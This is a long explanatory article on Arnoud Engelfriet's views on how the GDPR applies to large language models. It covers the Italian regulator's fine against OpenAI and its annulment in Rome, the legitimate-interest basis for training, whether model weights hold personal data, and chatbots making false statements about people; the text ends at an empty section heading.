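# Arnoud Engelfriet on the GDPR, large language models and automated decisions

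## Engelfriet, the GDPR and the Italian case against ChatGPT

Arnoud Engelfriet (born 1974) is a Dutch IT lawyer and European patent attorney with a background in computer science. He writes Ius Mentis, a popular Dutch blog on IT and law, and is a partner and Chief Knowledge Officer at ICTRecht, a legal consultancy in Amsterdam. According to the biography that accompanies his *AI and Algorithms*, he has published more than a dozen books, lectures part-time at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam and was the main designer of AI Lynn Legal, a program that scans contracts.

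*AI and Algorithms* (2024) is a handbook for lawyers, compliance officers and product managers. Much of it covers the EU's AI Act and ethical guidelines for AI, but one chapter deals with data protection, including automated decisions about people. ICTRecht uses the book in CAICO, its course for AI compliance officers, where Engelfriet is the principal lecturer.

### The GDPR, through one example

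The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR, in Dutch the AVG) has applied across the European Union since May 2018. It also binds companies outside the EU that offer services to people inside it, whether or not those people pay. It contains no rules specific to language models, so regulators and courts have to apply its general concepts to them.

An invented example illustrates those concepts. A chess club in Utrecht lists its board on its website, naming Anna Bakker as treasurer. A company that builds a language model copies the page, along with many others, into its training set, the text from which the model will learn.

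The line about Bakker is personal data, which means information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. It remains personal data even though anyone can read it online, and it would be personal data even if she had never been the club's treasurer. Bakker is the data subject. The controller is whoever decides why and how to process the data. The club is the controller for the website, and the AI company, which Bakker has probably never heard of, is the controller for the copy in the training set.

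Processing means almost anything done with data, from collecting and copying to deleting, and a controller needs a lawful basis for all of it. Article 6 lists six: consent, a contract with the data subject, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and legitimate interest. The AI company has no contract with Bakker and never asked for her consent. Its most likely basis is legitimate interest, which requires that the interest is real, that the processing is necessary to serve it, and that the interest is not outweighed by her rights.

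A controller must also set its purpose in advance and may not later use the data in a way incompatible with that purpose. The club published Bakker's name so that members would know whom to pay, while the company wants to use it to train software to write. With some exceptions, both must tell her what they are doing with her data. Both must also be able to prove that they follow the rules, a duty known as accountability.

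The accuracy principle is the duty to keep personal data correct and to erase or rectify what is wrong. If Bakker steps down and the club updates its page, the copy in the training set still lists her as treasurer.

The GDPR gives her several ways to act on this. She can ask the company whether it holds data about her and obtain a copy (access, Article 15). She can have errors corrected (rectification, Article 16) and, under certain conditions, have the data deleted (erasure, Article 17). Where the company relies on legitimate interest, she can also object to its use of the data (Article 21), and it must then stop unless it shows compelling grounds that outweigh her interests. These rights are fairly easy to apply to a membership list, but harder to apply to a language model.

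### How a language model produces text

The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), a decision by Italy's data protection authority, defines a large language model as a probabilistic model of a natural language. Such a model works because human languages are highly redundant, so the next word can often be predicted from the words before it. During training, software cuts text into small units called tokens, and for each stretch of text the model computes the probability of every possible next token. The software then adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. After many repetitions, developers usually refine the model with examples and ratings from people, which is called fine-tuning. To answer a question, the program computes the probabilities for the next token, picks one, adds it to the text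 and repeats the process. Asked for the treasurer of the Utrecht chess club, a model may produce "Anna Bakker" because it learned that sequence, or another Dutch name because that also fits the pattern. The procedure doesn't include looking up a record and checking it, and the result can be a hallucination, a false statement that the model presents as fact.

OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, told the Garante that its training text came from the public internet, from licensed sources, and from users and hired trainers. Chiara (2025) reports in *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* that 99 percent of the text used in pre-training was public, from sources such as Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. OpenAI also said that it left out sites with large volumes of personal data and collected nothing from the dark web. Pages with little personal data, such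 as a small club's page naming its treasurer, could easily pass such a filter.

### The order of March 2023 and the return of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, when it had no establishment in the EU. On 20 March 2023 a software bug showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed paying subscribers' names, e-mail addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their credit cards. OpenAI notified 440 affected users in Italy. The Garante learned of the incident from the press and opened an investigation on its own initiative. The investigation soon went well beyond the bug.

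Ten days later, on 30 March, its president issued an urgent order temporarily forbidding OpenAI to process the personal data of people in Italy. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) sets out the grounds. OpenAI did not inform the people whose data it collected, and it had no lawful basis for training its algorithms on those data. ChatGPT's output about people was not always accurate. OpenAI also did nothing to keep out children under 13, although its terms excluded them. The Garante cited Articles 5 (the general principles, including accuracy), 6 (lawful basis), 8 (children's consent), 13 (information to data subjects) and 25 (data protection by design), and gave OpenAI 20 days to report what it had done.

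OpenAI responded by cutting off access to ChatGPT from Italy. In *ChatGPT e privacy*, the Italian journalist Giovannelli (2023) reports using the chatbot for work on the morning of 31 March and finding it unreachable that evening. OpenAI promised refunds to Italian users who had bought a subscription in March, in a message that appears in Security Affairs' *Italy's Data Protection Authority temporarily blocks ChatGPT over privacy concerns*.

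OpenAI and the Garante met by video on 5 April. On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend its order if OpenAI accepted the nine conditions listed in *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). Several protected people who had never used ChatGPT. OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining how it collected and used data for training, and offer anyone connecting from Italy a tool for objecting to this processing. It also had to provide a tool for correcting false personal data in ChatGPT's output, or for erasing the data where correction was impossible with current technology. Someone in Italy in Anna Bakker's position could have used both tools without an account.

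OpenAI could no longer rely on contract as the lawful basis for training on its own users' data and had to choose between consent and legitimate interest. The remaining conditions covered the placement of the privacy notice, an opt-out for users, age checks, and an information campaign in the Italian mass media whose content the Garante had to approve.

On 28 April OpenAI wrote that it had met the seven conditions due by the end of the month. It had chosen legitimate interest as its legal basis. It had less to offer on correction, which it was still researching. In the meantime people could send an e-mail or fill in a form. That was apparently enough for the time being. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* puts ChatGPT's return on the same day. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* mentions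 a more visible privacy policy and a new form that let EU citizens refuse the use of their data for training.

For the campaign, OpenAI placed notices in the newspapers *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa* in mid-May and pointed to an interview with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not agreed the content with it beforehand. It found OpenAI's later proposal, with messages on radio and television, below expectations too.

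### From the notice of breaches to the fine

The investigation continued after the order was suspended. On 26 January 2024 the Garante sent OpenAI a formal notice of alleged breaches, which it made public the following Monday. The Hacker News' *Italian Data Protection Watchdog Accuses ChatGPT of Privacy Violations* (2024) quotes the Garante as saying it would also take into account the work of a ChatGPT task force set up by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities.

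Less than three weeks later, on 15 February 2024, the Irish data protection authority formally recognised OpenAI Ireland, a subsidiary that OpenAI had founded in March 2023, as the company's establishment in the EU. This recognition would decide the case. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop, if a company has a main or single establishment in the EU, the authority of that country leads on processing that affects people in several countries, and the other authorities cooperate with it. The Irish authority therefore became OpenAI's lead authority that day.

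The Garante concluded that it could still punish violations that had ended before 15 February, and had to refer to Ireland only those that were continuing. On that basis, it adopted its decision on 2 November 2024 and published it on 20 December. It fined OpenAI 15 million euros, which Chiara puts at 1.58 percent of the company's worldwide turnover for 2023. It also ordered a six-month information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet, the first time it had used that power.

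The finding on lawful basis was narrower than the headlines suggested. The Garante held that OpenAI's documents did not prove the company had identified a lawful basis for training by the time ChatGPT launched. It left Ireland to decide whether legitimate interest could justify the training at all. It also passed the accuracy issue to Ireland, because it regarded that breach as continuing.

On transparency, the Garante found that the privacy policy in force in March 2023 was available only in English, was placed where new users could not read it before entering their data, and contained no information about training. It counted the missing age checks and the failed media campaign of 2023 as further violations. OpenAI had reported the March bug only to the Irish authority, assuming that it would inform the others. The Garante held that OpenAI should have notified the authority of every country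 with affected users, because it had no recognised establishment in Ireland at the time.

### The annulment in Rome

OpenAI challenged the decision before the Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, on ten grounds. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full 15 million. On 18 March 2026 it annulled the decision on the first ground alone, that the Garante lacked competence to make it.

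Judge Damiana Colla accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened the proceedings in January 2024, but held that the whole file should have gone to Dublin once Ireland had recognised OpenAI's establishment. She relied on a 2019 opinion of the EDPB, which is not binding but carries weight as guidance. Under that opinion, a company that sets up in the EU while proceedings are pending can use the one-stop-shop, and the case moves to the new lead authority unless a final decision has already been made. The Garante replied that the opinion covered only continuing violations. The judge disagreed because, in the opinion's wording, the problem concerns "mainly" such violations, and so not exclusively. She added that the Garante's distinction would force a court to examine the merits of each breach to determine which authority was competent.

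The court's full reasoning shows that the ruling did not overturn the substance of the Garante's decision, although Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written the day after the hearing, reported that it did. The court did not consider the nine other grounds, including those on lawful basis and transparency, so the judgment does not settle whether OpenAI committed the alleged breaches.

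*Establish, Then Escape?*, an analysis on the European Law Blog, argues that the judgment excludes the Garante without showing how the Irish authority could punish conduct that ended before any Irish establishment existed. If the Irish authority cannot, no authority can, and a company could escape pending fines across Europe by opening an EU office at the right moment. The article's example is DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot developer that has no establishment in the EU, so about a dozen European authorities are investigating it in parallel.

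The worry is reasonable, though the gap is not certain. Under the EDPB opinion, the proceedings continue before the new lead authority, which implies that this authority can deal with what is in the file. The article's other complaint is that the court brushed aside the distinction between finished and continuing breaches without examining it. This is too harsh, since the judge spent several paragraphs explaining why the distinction could not settle competence. The article suggests that the EU's Court of Justice should decide whether the one-stop-shop reaches back that far.

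Digital Policy Alert's timeline ends with the annulment and lists no further appeal. The fine is therefore void, and as far as is known in late 2026, the Italian case is closed.

### Engelfriet's first reaction

Engelfriet had already commented on his blog during the 20 days OpenAI had to answer the first order. Bouwer quotes the post at some length in *Italy bans ChatGPT; tool falls short in many areas*. Engelfriet wrote that the ban covered only people in Italy, but that the reasons for it were fundamental and he did not see why the outcome should differ in the Netherlands or elsewhere. In particular, he asked whether OpenAI had any lawful basis for training on text from the web, and whether a program that predicts words can satisfy the accuracy principle when it writes about real people.

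## Whether training on web text has a lawful basis

Engelfriet doubts that OpenAI had a lawful basis, and Bouwer quotes the main parts of his argument. OpenAI processed personal data when it collected text from the whole web, but its privacy statement did not really address this, so nobody could tell which lawful basis the company had in mind. Engelfriet argues that a company that does not state its basis beforehand is by definition in the wrong. He expects the same outcome in the Netherlands, which fits with the GDPR applying in the same words in every member state.

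Engelfriet also thought that building a language model to produce text about people, for users to do anything they like with, would breach the GDPR however one looked at it, even if OpenAI had announced that purpose. A fuller privacy statement would therefore not have been enough for him.

Much of this argument is not in dispute. When members of the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, asked about ChatGPT in the 2022–2023 session, the government answered that processing without one of the six bases is unlawful. The weak step is inferring that OpenAI had no basis because it did not announce one.

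### Failing to announce a basis and failing to have one

Article 6 of the GDPR requires a lawful basis, while Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to tell people which basis it uses and, if that is legitimate interest, what the interest is. Article 13 covers data that the controller collects from the person, such as a user's conversations with ChatGPT, and requires the controller to provide this information when it collects the data. Article 14 covers data from other sources, such as the chess club's page about Anna Bakker, and allows up to a month. Engelfriet's "beforehand" is therefore stricter than the law for scraped text.

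The controller must choose a legal basis before it starts, and OpenAI handled this poorly. The Landsadvocaat's *Gebruik generatieve AI-tools* (2023), a legal opinion that the Dutch state's law firm wrote for the interior ministry, reports that OpenAI first relied on contract for the initial training and switched to legitimate interest only after the Italian order. A contract with ChatGPT's users could not have covered Bakker, who had not signed up.

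Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice bear on whether a missing privacy notice makes processing unlawful. In the earlier one, C-60/22 of May 2023, the German migration office had sent an asylum seeker's electronic file to a court. The office had apparently neither kept a complete record of its processing (Article 30) nor made the required arrangement on joint responsibility (Article 26). The Court held that such failures do not in themselves make processing unlawful in the sense that entitles a person to erasure. By analogy, a regulator could punish a missing privacy notice as a breach, but the processing would keep its lawful basis.

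*Mousse* (C-394/23, January 2025) undermines that analogy. The French rail company SNCF Connect made people who bought tickets online choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame", and the association Mousse complained. The Court held, among other things, that a company cannot rely on legitimate interest unless, when collecting customers' data, it told them which interest it was pursuing, so for this basis informing people is a condition of lawful processing.

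This step in Engelfriet's argument therefore has better support now than when he made it, at least for data that OpenAI collected from its own users. The position is less clear for scraped text, because *Mousse* was decided under Article 13, while scraped text falls under Article 14. Under that article, a controller need not inform people individually if doing so is impossible or would take a disproportionate effort. The Landsadvocaat points out that, according to European guidance, this exception is meant for controllers that hold data about very many people and do not know how to reach them. Even then, the controller has to protect those people in other ways, including by making the information public. OpenAI could easily have put a page about its training data on its website in 2022.

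Together, the two rulings most plausibly mean that OpenAI could not rely on legitimate interest for scraped data while it had published nothing about the scraping. This is an inference, because neither case concerned scraping. Even if it is correct, "by definition" is too strong, because the Court tied the consequence to legitimate interest, not to all six bases.

### Whether "a language model" is a purpose

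Article 5 requires a purpose that is specified, explicit and legitimate. Engelfriet and others thought that AI developers fell short of this requirement. noyb, the privacy organisation led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, complained in 2024 that Meta wanted to feed the data of more than 400 million people into "artificial intelligence" without indicating what the systems were for. *European Data Protection Board*, Erasmus University Rotterdam's commentary on the EDPB's later guidance, says that a developer cannot rely on legitimate interest without a well-defined, transparent and legally acceptable purpose.

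However, Engelfriet's version of the objection conflates the developer's purpose with what its customers do afterwards. A telephone company has a clear purpose even though it does not know what callers will discuss. The comparison is limited, because a telephone network does not compose statements about the people under discussion, but it shows that open-ended use by customers need not make the supplier's own purpose vague. According to ICTRecht's *May Meta use your data to train AI?*, an unsigned article from Engelfriet's firm, the EDPB accepts building a chatbot as a legitimate interest, along with detecting fraud and improving security. Training a model for a chatbot would then probably be an adequate purpose if the company explains what sort of model it is and what it should be able to do, but giving only "AI" as the purpose would probably not be enough.

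### The case for legitimate interest

Legitimate interest is the only realistic lawful basis for training on web text because, as IAPP's *Using special categories of data for training LLMs* explains, a developer cannot get consent from everyone whose data a scraper might pick up. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, AP) reaches the same conclusion in its guidance on scraping, which Privacy-Web reproduces, and adds that a company needs this basis even for information that anyone can read online.

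In *Tutti Frutti guaranteed*, the Berlin lawyer Härting attacked the Italian Garante's order within days. He wrote that training data almost always include some personal data, and that translation software could not exist without them. He thought it naive or foolish to insist on everyone's consent, because that would end AI in Europe. The weighing of interests was then the only legal basis left, and he objected that the Garante had not explained why OpenAI would fail that test. He also suspected the Garante of wanting OpenAI to inform each person separately, which he considered impossible.

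Härting was right about the missing explanation, and the Garante did not give one in its final decision either. His warning about the end of AI is weaker as a legal argument, because the GDPR has no exemption for useful technology, although usefulness counts when interests are weighed. He also expected a harsher notice requirement than the public notice the Garante soon accepted.

The Landsadvocaat reached a similar view more cautiously. The ministry had asked whether civil servants could lawfully use tools such as ChatGPT. The firm answered in October 2023 that no principle or requirement in the GDPR fundamentally prevents the development of generative AI, and that a developer can, under certain conditions, rely on legitimate interest for its training data. It based this partly on the French regulator's decision about Clearview AI, a company that scraped photographs of faces for facial recognition.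 The regulator had written that public availability does not give general permission to reuse data, and that a company's economic interest must be weighed against people's rights and reasonable expectations. The firm inferred that a commercial developer's interest can at least be considered in that weighing. The inference is fair, but the decision is weak support because Clearview's own reliance on legitimate interest failed and the company was fined 20 million euros.

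The rest of the opinion is much less favourable to developers. According to the opinion, they can inform people, limit the data, keep it accurate and honour individual rights only with substantial investment. The firm advised the state not to use online AI tools until regulators had given more guidance, or to use them only under strict conditions.

The lawful basis for training on web text is most doubtful for special categories of data, such as those on health, religion or sexual orientation. Article 9 prohibits processing them unless a specific exception applies, and legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions. The Court of Justice also reads the categories broadly, so the name of someone's partner can be enough if it reveals sexual orientation. If a chess club's website mentions that a member missed a season because of chemotherapy, an AI company that scrapes the page has copied health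 data. Any large scrape will contain pages like this. Explicit consent is practically impossible to obtain for scraped pages, and the exception for scientific research requires, among other things, a public interest. This is arguably a more serious problem for OpenAI than the missing notice, but the passages that Bouwer quotes from Engelfriet don't mention it.

### The Dutch regulator and the tennis association

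For a while, events in the Netherlands were largely as Engelfriet had expected. Pinsent Masons' *Dutch web-scraping guidance warns businesses of GDPR breach risks* reports that in May 2024 the AP warned that scraping personal data for purposes such as AI training is "almost always" a violation. Morgan Lewis' *EU Regulator Adopts Restrictive GDPR Position on Data Scraping Impacting AI Technologies* (2024) reports that Dutch lawmakers and the European Commission criticised this position.

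The AP also held that a legitimate interest must be one the law recognises, and that a commercial interest does not qualify. The government set out this view in an answer to the Tweede Kamer. If that view were correct, hardly any AI company could use this basis. The Court of Justice rejected it in October 2024, in a case about the Dutch tennis association KNLTB, which had sold members' data to sponsors.

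Engelfriet welcomed the judgment in a blog post quoted by Recruitment Matters. He wrote that the AP's position had finally gone into the bin, but he expected little to change in practice. A company may now cite a commercial interest, but the balance of interests must still favour it, and it must build in safeguards and allow for an opt-out. The post is not about AI, and he retracts nothing from 2023 in it. It makes clear that he does not object in principle to companies using legitimate interest for profit, so his complaint about OpenAI is best read as a complaint about how the company went about it.

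### The EDPB's three steps

In December 2024, at the Irish authority's request, the EDPB (2024) issued Opinion 28/2024 to give regulators a common approach. The opinion explains what the three conditions of legitimate interest mean for AI developers.

The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real, not speculative. After the tennis judgment this is usually the easy part.

The processing is not necessary if the developer could achieve the same result with less personal data or none. Bakker can argue that the model would be no worse without her name. The developer can answer that the same is true of every individual name, but that it cannot find and remove all of them from billions of pages without damaging the text. The strength of that answer depends on how good the filters are, so a developer that has not tried any will struggle to defend it.

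When regulators weigh the interests, they look at the kind of data, the possible harm, what people could reasonably expect and what the developer has done to limit the effects. Bakker's position at the club is fairly harmless information, but she has no relationship with the developer and had no reason to expect it to use the club's page. The developer has a stronger case if it leaves out sites with sensitive content, does not scrape websites that refuse it, and lets people object before training starts.

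The EDPB did not apply the test to ChatGPT or any other product, so both sides can cite the test. The Dutch government takes it as qualified permission. In 2025 the government told the Tweede Kamer that training on users' data is allowed under certain conditions, and in another answer it said that the GDPR leaves room to do so without consent.

### Meta before the court in Cologne

A German court had to apply the test within months. Meta had announced that from 27 May 2025 it would train its AI on what adult users in Europe had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram. ICTRecht doubted that this was lawful. It thought that anonymised or synthetic data might serve the same purpose, and that people who had posted a holiday photo years ago did not expect it to be used for training.

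*German Consumer Group Loses Bid to Halt Meta's AI Data Use* (Techlife News, 2025) reports that the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a request by the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW to stop Meta from using data for AI. The court made only a summary examination because the proceedings were urgent. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective, less intrusive alternative, and found that this interest outweighed the interests of users, who could object or make their posts private.

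This is the best judicial support so far for training without consent, and it goes against the doubts at Engelfriet's own firm. It is less help to a company that scrapes the web, because Meta had told its users what it planned to do and given them time to refuse. OpenAI did neither for the people in its training data before it launched ChatGPT, and someone like Bakker would not have known whom to write to.

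### The proposed clause on AI training

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding an Article 88c to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, the article would recognise developing and operating AI as a potential legitimate interest, still subject to necessity and balancing tests. People would get an unconditional right to object, which they do not have under the present Article 21.

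In *The Digital Omnibus and the future of the GDPR*, ICTRecht expected the clause to give developers more certainty but otherwise change little, because they already rely on legitimate interest. The firm was more worried about a second proposal, an exception that would let developers process special categories of data. This article is also unsigned, so it cannot be attributed to Engelfriet.

Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported in April 2026 that the member states negotiating in the Council were explicitly against the clause. By June it was gone from the draft, and Denmark complained in the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026) that hardly any simplification for AI remained. The clause returned in October. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und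 Co*, reports that Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected because the GDPR is meant to be technology-neutral, and that Spain wanted companies to keep having to justify their use of real data.

The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreement on 21 October. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Germany had just proposed taking some companies out of the GDPR altogether, so it was hardly voting for stricter rules.

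Lawyers and activists already disagree about what the agreed text, now numbered Article 88bis, would do. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reads it as confirming that developers may rely on legitimate interest but must still weigh the interests involved, because that basis requires it. The right to object would cover all AI processing, whatever its basis. A training set could contain special categories of data only incidentally. A developer that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's output and away from third parties.

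noyb's *AI* (2026) takes the text to mean that the company's interest automatically prevails, and calls this "digital expropriation". Cornelißen has the better of the argument on the balancing test, since a reference to Article 6(1)(f) brings in the whole of that provision, including the part about people's overriding rights. But noyb is right that the safeguards add little. The duties it mentions mostly apply already, and the Council has replaced the Commission's unconditional right to object with a reference to the conditional one in Article 21. In practice, regulators might also become reluctant to rule against an activity that the GDPR mentions by name.

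None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027, and only then can it start negotiating with the Council. According to Ströbele Romero, Parliament's two lead negotiators were working through more than 1,500 amendments in October and disagreed widely. The Social Democrat Marina Kaljurand ruled out any compromise on data protection, while Aura Salla of the centre-right European People's Party called for "a real deregulation agenda".

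## Personal data in models and false statements about people

A developer with a lawful basis for training must still keep personal data accurate and let people see, correct and erase their data. In 2023, Engelfriet doubted that OpenAI could do this. He doubted that a program that predicts words can be accurate about people, and Bouwer reports his remark that nobody knows what the model contains about them. He also questioned whether people could withdraw their consent, have themselves removed from the dataset or find out who was asking about them. No later post by Engelfriet on chatbots that spread falsehoods about people was found, so this account of his view relies on these brief remarks.

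The remark about consent is slightly off. People whose names came from scraped pages never consented, so they have nothing to withdraw and would have to object or ask for erasure. The other difficulties he raises are real, but how serious they are depends on where the data are.

Suppose the Utrecht chess club's website gives Anna Bakker's date of birth as 3 May 1958, when she was born on 3 May 1985. When a developer copies the page into a model's training text, the wrong date is copied too. It may also end up in the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and in the chatbot's output when someone asks how old Bakker is.

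The training text is an ordinary collection of files, so the developer can search it for Anna Bakker's name, show her the line and delete it, although she may have to help the developer tell her apart from others with the same name. The GDPR also clearly applies to output that a reader can connect with her. Lawyers disagree about whether the model's weights contain personal data, and Bakker's rights extend to the model itself only if it contains data about her.

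### Whether the weights contain personal data

The Hamburg data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model stores no personal data, because training turns text into abstract mathematical representations and probabilities (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025, *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*). The Danish authority has taken the same position. The model file contains a list of word fragments and many numbers, but no entry for Bakker. On this view, she could not demand erasure from the model, but she would keep her rights over the training text and the output. IAPP's *Ghosts in the algorithm* describes Hamburg's approach as focused on outputs. The approach has a practical advantage, since a student who downloads a model doesn't become responsible for data about millions of strangers.

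Nolte and colleagues, of the University of Tübingen, reply that the format is irrelevant. Nobody can recognise a face in the raw bytes of a JPEG file, yet a photograph of an identifiable person is personal data. They also cite estimates that models memorise between 0.1 and 10 percent of their training text word for word. Large models memorise the most, and frequently repeated passages are the most likely to be memorised. They conclude that if someone can extract personal data from a model by reasonable means, the model is itself personal data, and storing or sharing it counts as processing.

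This is a good answer to Hamburg's argument about format, but it proves less about Bakker. The percentages cover text of every kind, and a model is especially unlikely to memorise a date that appears once on a small club's website. The researchers' own example is the name of the American president, which they chose partly to avoid exposing someone less well known.

The EDPB's opinion of December 2024 requires a case-by-case assessment of whether a model is anonymous. A developer may treat its model as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data used in training, or obtain them through queries, by means that people can reasonably be expected to use. The developer needs evidence for this, such as the results of attempted extractions. Nolte and colleagues infer that most models will count as personal data. That is plausible for large chatbots, but the EDPB said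 only that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous.

VISCHER's *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), a blog post by a Swiss law firm, argues that whether a language model contains personal data depends on who is using it. The model contains personal data for a given user only if that user is reasonably likely to enter a prompt that produces the data, and if those who see the output can identify the person. The firm's example is Donald Trump's date of birth, 14 June 1946. His name and the date appear together so often in training texts that a prompt with one will produce the other. A prompt asking who was born in June 1946 produces a mixture of right and wrong names, because the model doesn't contain a table of birthdays.

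VISCHER also distinguishes between what a model has memorised and what it makes up. A program that combines names and dates at random can produce a statement about a real person that was never stored in it. Similarly, a chatbot with no good basis for Bakker's date of birth may still output a plausible one. That output is personal data, and probably false, even though the weights contained nothing about her.

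The EU's Court of Justice strongly supported this relative approach in September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P). The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular and passed them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes instead of names. The Court held that such coded data are not always personal data for everyone, since a recipient may have no reasonable means of identifying who wrote the comments. They remained personal data for the Board, which could link the codes to names, and the Board had to judge from its own position whether to tell people about Deloitte.

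The judgment doesn't concern language models, but it makes a single answer for everybody harder to defend, whether Hamburg's "no" or a general "yes". A company that uses a downloaded model only to sort invoices may well have no personal data in the weights. OpenAI, by contrast, offers its chatbot to the public, and with so many users, somebody is reasonably likely to ask about almost any person whose details the model has memorised. Engelfriet's worry about what the model contains is therefore justified for ChatGPT, but not automatically for every organisation that runs a language model.

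### Whether a guess can breach the accuracy principle

The sentence "Anna Bakker was born on 3 May 1958" is information about her, whether it comes from a population register or from a calculation of probabilities. It is less clear that the sentence breaches the accuracy principle if the date is wrong. Under Article 5(1)(d), accuracy depends on the purpose of the processing, and controllers must take every reasonable step to erase or correct errors but need not guarantee that there are none.

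OpenAI's best argument rests on *Nowak* (C-434/16, 2017), in which the Court of Justice held that a candidate's exam answers are personal data, but that the candidate can't use the right to rectification to correct wrong answers afterwards. The purpose of the answers is to record what the candidate knew, and wrong answers do that accurately. OpenAI could similarly argue that the purpose of a language model is to produce plausible text, and that a wrong date is as plausible as the right one.

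That works for a short story with a treasurer called Anna Bakker, but it is unconvincing when a user asks for her date of birth and the company offers the chatbot as a way to get answers. The EDPB's ChatGPT task force made a similar point in May 2024. It accepted that the purpose of training is not necessarily to provide accurate information, but said that users are likely to take the output as fact and that the accuracy principle applies in any case.

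The task force also said that providers should warn users that the text may be wrong or made up, but it treated this as a transparency measure that does not satisfy the accuracy principle. In noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), the organisation's lawyer Kleanthi Sardeli says more bluntly that a disclaimer "does not make the law go away". She is right that a disclaimer is not enough. It may lead a careful user to check Bakker's age elsewhere, and a regulator could count it among the reasonable steps, but it does not correct the error.

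The Garante's case against OpenAI could have settled the matter, but the Garante left accuracy to Ireland. The breaches behind the fine, which the Tribunale di Roma lists in its judgment, therefore don't include inaccuracy. The Garante had earlier required OpenAI to erase data it could not correct, which at least shows that the Garante did not accept technical difficulty as a reason to do nothing.

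### The complaints by noyb

Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024) reported on the complaint noyb filed with the Austrian regulator that April. A public figure had asked OpenAI to correct or erase a wrong date of birth. According to IAPP, OpenAI replied that it could only prevent the error by blocking all information about him, and that this would violate its freedom to inform and the public's right to be informed. noyb also complained that OpenAI had not told the man which data about him it processed, which is the same point Engelfriet makes about access.

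OpenAI's reply is somewhat persuasive for a public figure, but much less so for someone like the treasurer of a chess club. It was also an awkward admission for the company, because the right to rectification has no exception for systems that cannot correct a single fact, and Article 25 requires controllers to consider such problems when they design the system.

The more serious complaint, in March 2025, concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who had asked ChatGPT about himself. It answered that he had been convicted of murdering two of his children and trying to murder a third, and sentenced to 21 years in prison. None of this had happened, but the answer correctly gave the number and gender of his children and the name of his home town. Those details make it hard to argue that the text was about no particular person, and they would make the story more believable to someone who knew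 him.

By the time noyb complained to Datatilsynet, the Norwegian data protection authority, ChatGPT had begun to search the web for people users asked about and no longer produced the story. noyb still wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model, and suggests a fine. It argues that the false data may remain in the system and that only retraining could guarantee their removal.

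The complaint's weakest argument is about what remains in the model. The murder story probably never appeared in the training text, and the model may have assembled it from common patterns in crime reports. In that case there may be no stored statement to erase, as VISCHER's distinction between memorised and invented data suggests. noyb's argument about the output is stronger, because the false statement was extremely harmful and OpenAI already knew that ChatGPT made things up about people. Datatilsynet would mainly have to decide which precautions OpenAI could reasonably have taken at the time.

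As far as is known in late 2026, Datatilsynet has not decided the complaint. That isn't unusual. *Norway took 2,453 days on Xandr, then cut the fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the same authority spent more than six and a half years on a case about an advertising company. Datatilsynet may also have to pass the complaint to the Irish authority, which is the lead authority for OpenAI.

### Defamation as an alternative

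Holmen could also consider suing for defamation. Binns and Edwards (2024), in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, compare the two routes, starting with Reuben Binns's own experience. A clickbait website quoted him on whether AI could replace a Harry Potter actor and called him a Cambridge professor. He works at Oxford and couldn't remember speaking to the website. He suspects that a language model wrote the quotation.

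The website would be hard to trace and might have no money, and a judgment against it would not stop a chatbot from producing the same quotation again. OpenAI is a more attractive defendant, but Binns and Edwards knew of no directly applicable ruling in Britain, the EU or the United States on whether the provider of a language model is a publisher. The closest precedents, which concern search engines, conflict. An English judge held in 2009 that Google did not publish the snippets its software generated, partly because no person reviewed them. Germany's highest civil court was less lenient toward Google in a 2013 case about its autocomplete suggestions.

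ChatGPT generated a false claim for a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in an American court and lost in 2025. The journalist had not believed the output, and the court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, attributes the loss to fairly conventional grounds, but sees open questions about reasonable reliance and the role of disclaimers.

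Under the GDPR, Bakker can ask for a correction without showing that anyone believed the wrong date or that it damaged her reputation. This is an advantage over defamation law, where courts mostly award damages after the event. Binns and Edwards therefore think that erasure and rectification may offer more meaningful protection, but add that researchers are still working out whether it is technically possible for developers to comply.

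### Repairing a wrong date of birth

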